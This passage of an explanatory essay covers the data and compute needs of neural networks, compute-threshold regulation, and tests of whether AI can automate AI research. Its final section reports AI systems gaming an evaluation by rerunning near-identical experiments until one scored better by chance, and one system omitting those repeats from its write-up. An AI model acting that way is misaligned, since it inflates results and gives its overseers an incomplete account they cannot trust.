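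That may be too high for most models. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some may have used more. Vladimir Nesov guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5 in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread about the disclosure.

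| Training run | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion parameters, 200 million tokens, one pass | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1/4,000 |
| Same, 100 passes | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1/40 |
| 100 trillion parameters, 100 billion sensory tokens, one pass | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1/8 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Hardware-based estimate for the largest models of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 |
| Sparse model with 250 trillion parameters, compute-optimal | 2 × 10²⁹ | 400 |
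| Dense model with 100 trillion parameters, compute-optimal | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 2,400 |

Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so that site would need nearly four years to train the sparse model and about 22 years to train the dense one. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the dense run would become feasible about five years after Grok 4.

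Text would run out before computing power. *model size scaling in 2023 2031* projects a model in 2028 that uses 2 × 10²⁸ operations, a tenth of what the sparse model needs, and already needs 4.5 times as much data as it has.

But if size made a network as sample-efficient as a person, nobody would need the compute-optimal run. A hundred passes through the words a person encounters in childhood and adolescence would be enough, and the largest data centre of late 2025 could do that much arithmetic in about a day. Memory is a tighter constraint, because training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter. The network would fill 1.6 petabytes, the memory of more than 11,000 Nvidia H200 chips, but several companies own far more chips than that. If the strong size explanation is right, these companies could already afford a network that learns language from as little text as a person does, not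 counting the cost of finding the right training settings.

Running the network would also take a lot of computation, since a dense model with 100 trillion parameters needs 20 times as much per token as one with 5 trillion. Distilling the large network into a smaller one might avoid most of that computation.

### Could one graphics card be enough?

A better algorithm could save computing as well as data, because the network would process fewer tokens. Training a trillion-parameter network on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If a new algorithm needed only 200 million tokens, and no more operations per token, the total would fall to 1.2 × 10²¹.

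Byrnes guesses that AI with human ability and speed would need about "one consumer gaming GPU", even to train it from scratch. He bases this mostly on his views about which calculations the brain does and how much computing they would take on a chip, rather than on sample efficiency. Explaining the whole data gap by evolution or the senses would therefore not refute his guess.

If the strong size explanation is right, his guess is wrong, because the network wouldn't fit in memory. A card with 32 gigabytes holds at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, about 1/1,600 of the 100 trillion it would need. Computation is less of an obstacle. At roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, a card does about 6 × 10²² operations in 18 years, which is enough to train a network with 50 billion parameters on 200 million tokens almost a thousand times. So the guess is conceivable for a learner that needs only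 a person's words, but much harder to defend if learning also requires extensive simulation or a large stream of video.

Knoche replies that most known ways to save data, such as EfficientZero V2's planning and writing new documents from old ones, use more computing. He thinks training human-level AI would take at least a thousand times more computing than the best consumer graphics card provides.

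He also describes an exception, in which Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 160 million tokens of changing grid patterns before training it on ordinary text. A different random rule generated each pattern, and the model had to work out the rule from the pattern so far. It later learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model without this first stage, and did better than one whose first stage used ten times as many tokens of web text. A method can therefore reduce both data and computing, although this saving is tiny compared with the gap between people and neural networks. Knoche's generalisation also covers only known methods, whereas Byrnes is guessing about one that nobody has found yet.

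If the human advantage comes from evolution instead, developers would have to design or rediscover what evolution built in over hundreds of millions of years. A curiosity drive might take a few lines of code, but Knoche expects the more specialised drives to take a lot of computing to recreate. If the advantage comes from earlier learning, pretraining already uses most of the computing and data needed, and later skills should require little more of either.

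### What self-driving cars could reveal

A teenager who practices driving for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers about 600 miles. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving system, roughly 17 million times the teenager's distance. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver, roughly 330,000 times the teenager's distance.

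These ratios overstate how much data the systems need. The companies had trained usable systems before their cars drove most of those miles, and a network learns little from an uneventful mile of motorway. The companies also want their cars to drive much more safely than a newly qualified teenager.

Knoche blames much of the remaining difference on the 32-billion-parameter limit of Tesla's onboard computer. Laboratories typically run a frontier language model on a server with 70 times as much memory as Tesla's computer. On this account, Tesla has to make up for a small network with a vast amount of driving, and each generation of onboard computer limits how reliable the car can become, however many miles Tesla adds. The fitted scaling laws make this more plausible for cars than for frontier language models, because enlarging a network saves the most data when it starts small and has trained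 on far more data than is optimal for its size.

Suppose Tesla installed a network 100 times larger and trained it on the same driving recordings. If size is the main reason people learn from less data, the car should make far fewer mistakes, and it should need only a small fraction of the recordings to match the old network. If the brain's algorithm is the main reason, the car should improve for a while and then level off, still needing thousands of times more practice than a teenager. If earlier learning matters most, the data the network trains on before driving should matter more than its size. A network of the present size might then need little driving practice if it had first learned from varied video and games.

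A real upgrade would be hard to interpret, because Tesla would probably change its data and software at the same time. The companies could test the effect of network size without waiting for new cars, because they train their networks in data centres. There they could give networks of several sizes the same recordings and compare them in a simulator. If the largest learned from far fewer miles, distillation might transfer much of its skill to a network small enough for the car.

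That possibility weakens Knoche's argument, because the car's memory limits what the final network can store but not the size of the network that learns first. If size alone cut the need for data a thousandfold, a company without Tesla's fleet could train a huge network on modest data and distil it into one that fits in the car. No company is known to have done so. Perhaps the small network can't store enough to handle rare situations, or the large one would need more data than the size explanation predicts.

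### Policies that control computing

Many proposals for governing AI rely on measures of computing because governments can count chips more easily than ideas. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ training operations, as 机器之心 notes.

If capable AI requires a brain-sized network trained compute-optimally, such a threshold would work well. Only a few companies or states could afford 10²⁹ operations or more, and they could hardly hide the data centre. But if a brain-sized network can learn from a person's words, a hundred passes over those words would take only 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of the threshold. A regulator who only counted operations would miss that run, though monitoring large clusters might still reveal the 11,000 chips.

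If a better algorithm is the main cause, a threshold could fail abruptly after one discovery, and limits on computing might not prevent the discovery. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that half of the past innovations it examines would have been possible even under very strict limits, such as eight H100 chips or the total computing used to train GPT-2. Those innovations may not account for half of the progress, but a determined group could do useful research with little hardware.

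Gradual progress also makes a fixed computing threshold less effective. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the computing needed for a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Older work that focused on pretraining found a fall of about threefold a year. Part of the faster fall may come from better data, including answers copied from stronger models, rather than better algorithms. Even at 16-fold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations one year would take about 6 × 10²⁴ the next.

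Anthropic has recommended an AI threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that it could burden small developers and so favour the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

The user backslashN worries that McCandlish's disclosure undermines Plan A, a proposal to publish algorithmic advances while monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing than Plan A assumes, an unmonitored cluster might be enough to train one. Another user concludes that a pause on development could not last as long. Nesov is less worried because he guesses that new methods have made pretraining only about three times as efficient since Fable 5, so matching Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations.

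A limit could instead depend on what a model has learned. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses an OpenAI proposal to base limits partly on pretraining loss. Such a limit would apply to a model that reached a low loss with little compute, whether because it was larger or because it used a better algorithm. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what the model gains from later reinforcement learning.

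Knoche's view is the most favourable to controls on training. He sees no sign of an undiscovered algorithm that would save both data and computing by orders of magnitude, so he expects dangerous training runs to remain large. He is less sure about controls on using trained models, because a model that took a data centre to train might run on a consumer graphics card, though he doubts it could improve itself much on that hardware.

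### Does poor sample efficiency matter commercially?

Patel argues that a machine can learn very inefficiently and still be profitable. He imagines a person who must read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. No employer would pay for that education, because the person would be old by the end and could work on only one project at a time. A laboratory can train a model on all that code at once and then run many copies. If teaching the model a skill costs $100 million and customers use the skill in a billion sessions, training adds ten cents to the cost of each session.

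This argument applies best to common tasks. Patel thinks some jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Robotics is harder still. A person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, but companies that have collected millions of hours of demonstrations still can't make robots do complex, open-ended work.

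Knoche similarly expects models to take over much work quickly, even if they always needed 100 times more data than people. People would keep an advantage where collecting the data, training the model and running it cost more than their wages, and where the work changes faster than developers can retrain the model.

### Can AI find a better algorithm?

According to Patel, the laboratories' plan for the remaining jobs is to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Those researchers would have to find a better learning method without having one themselves.

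Epoch AI tested part of this plan in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, with no internet access. Each had to beat a strong baseline by inventing a way to further train an existing model. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI system had trained on the SDPO paper.

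Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it slowed training. When the researchers accounted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15 per cent. The method also seemed to copy earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both systems repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up.

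Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper also fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several failed experiments. So implementing ideas was an obstacle, as well as coming up with them. The company Prime Intellect also had agents do AI research without internet access. Their best results combined techniques similar to published ones, and no run produced a fundamentally new method.

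These tests make it unlikely that the models of mid-2026 could find a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency on their own. They are weaker evidence about later models or about people working with AI. Owen and Bye tested only one invention, and they note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.
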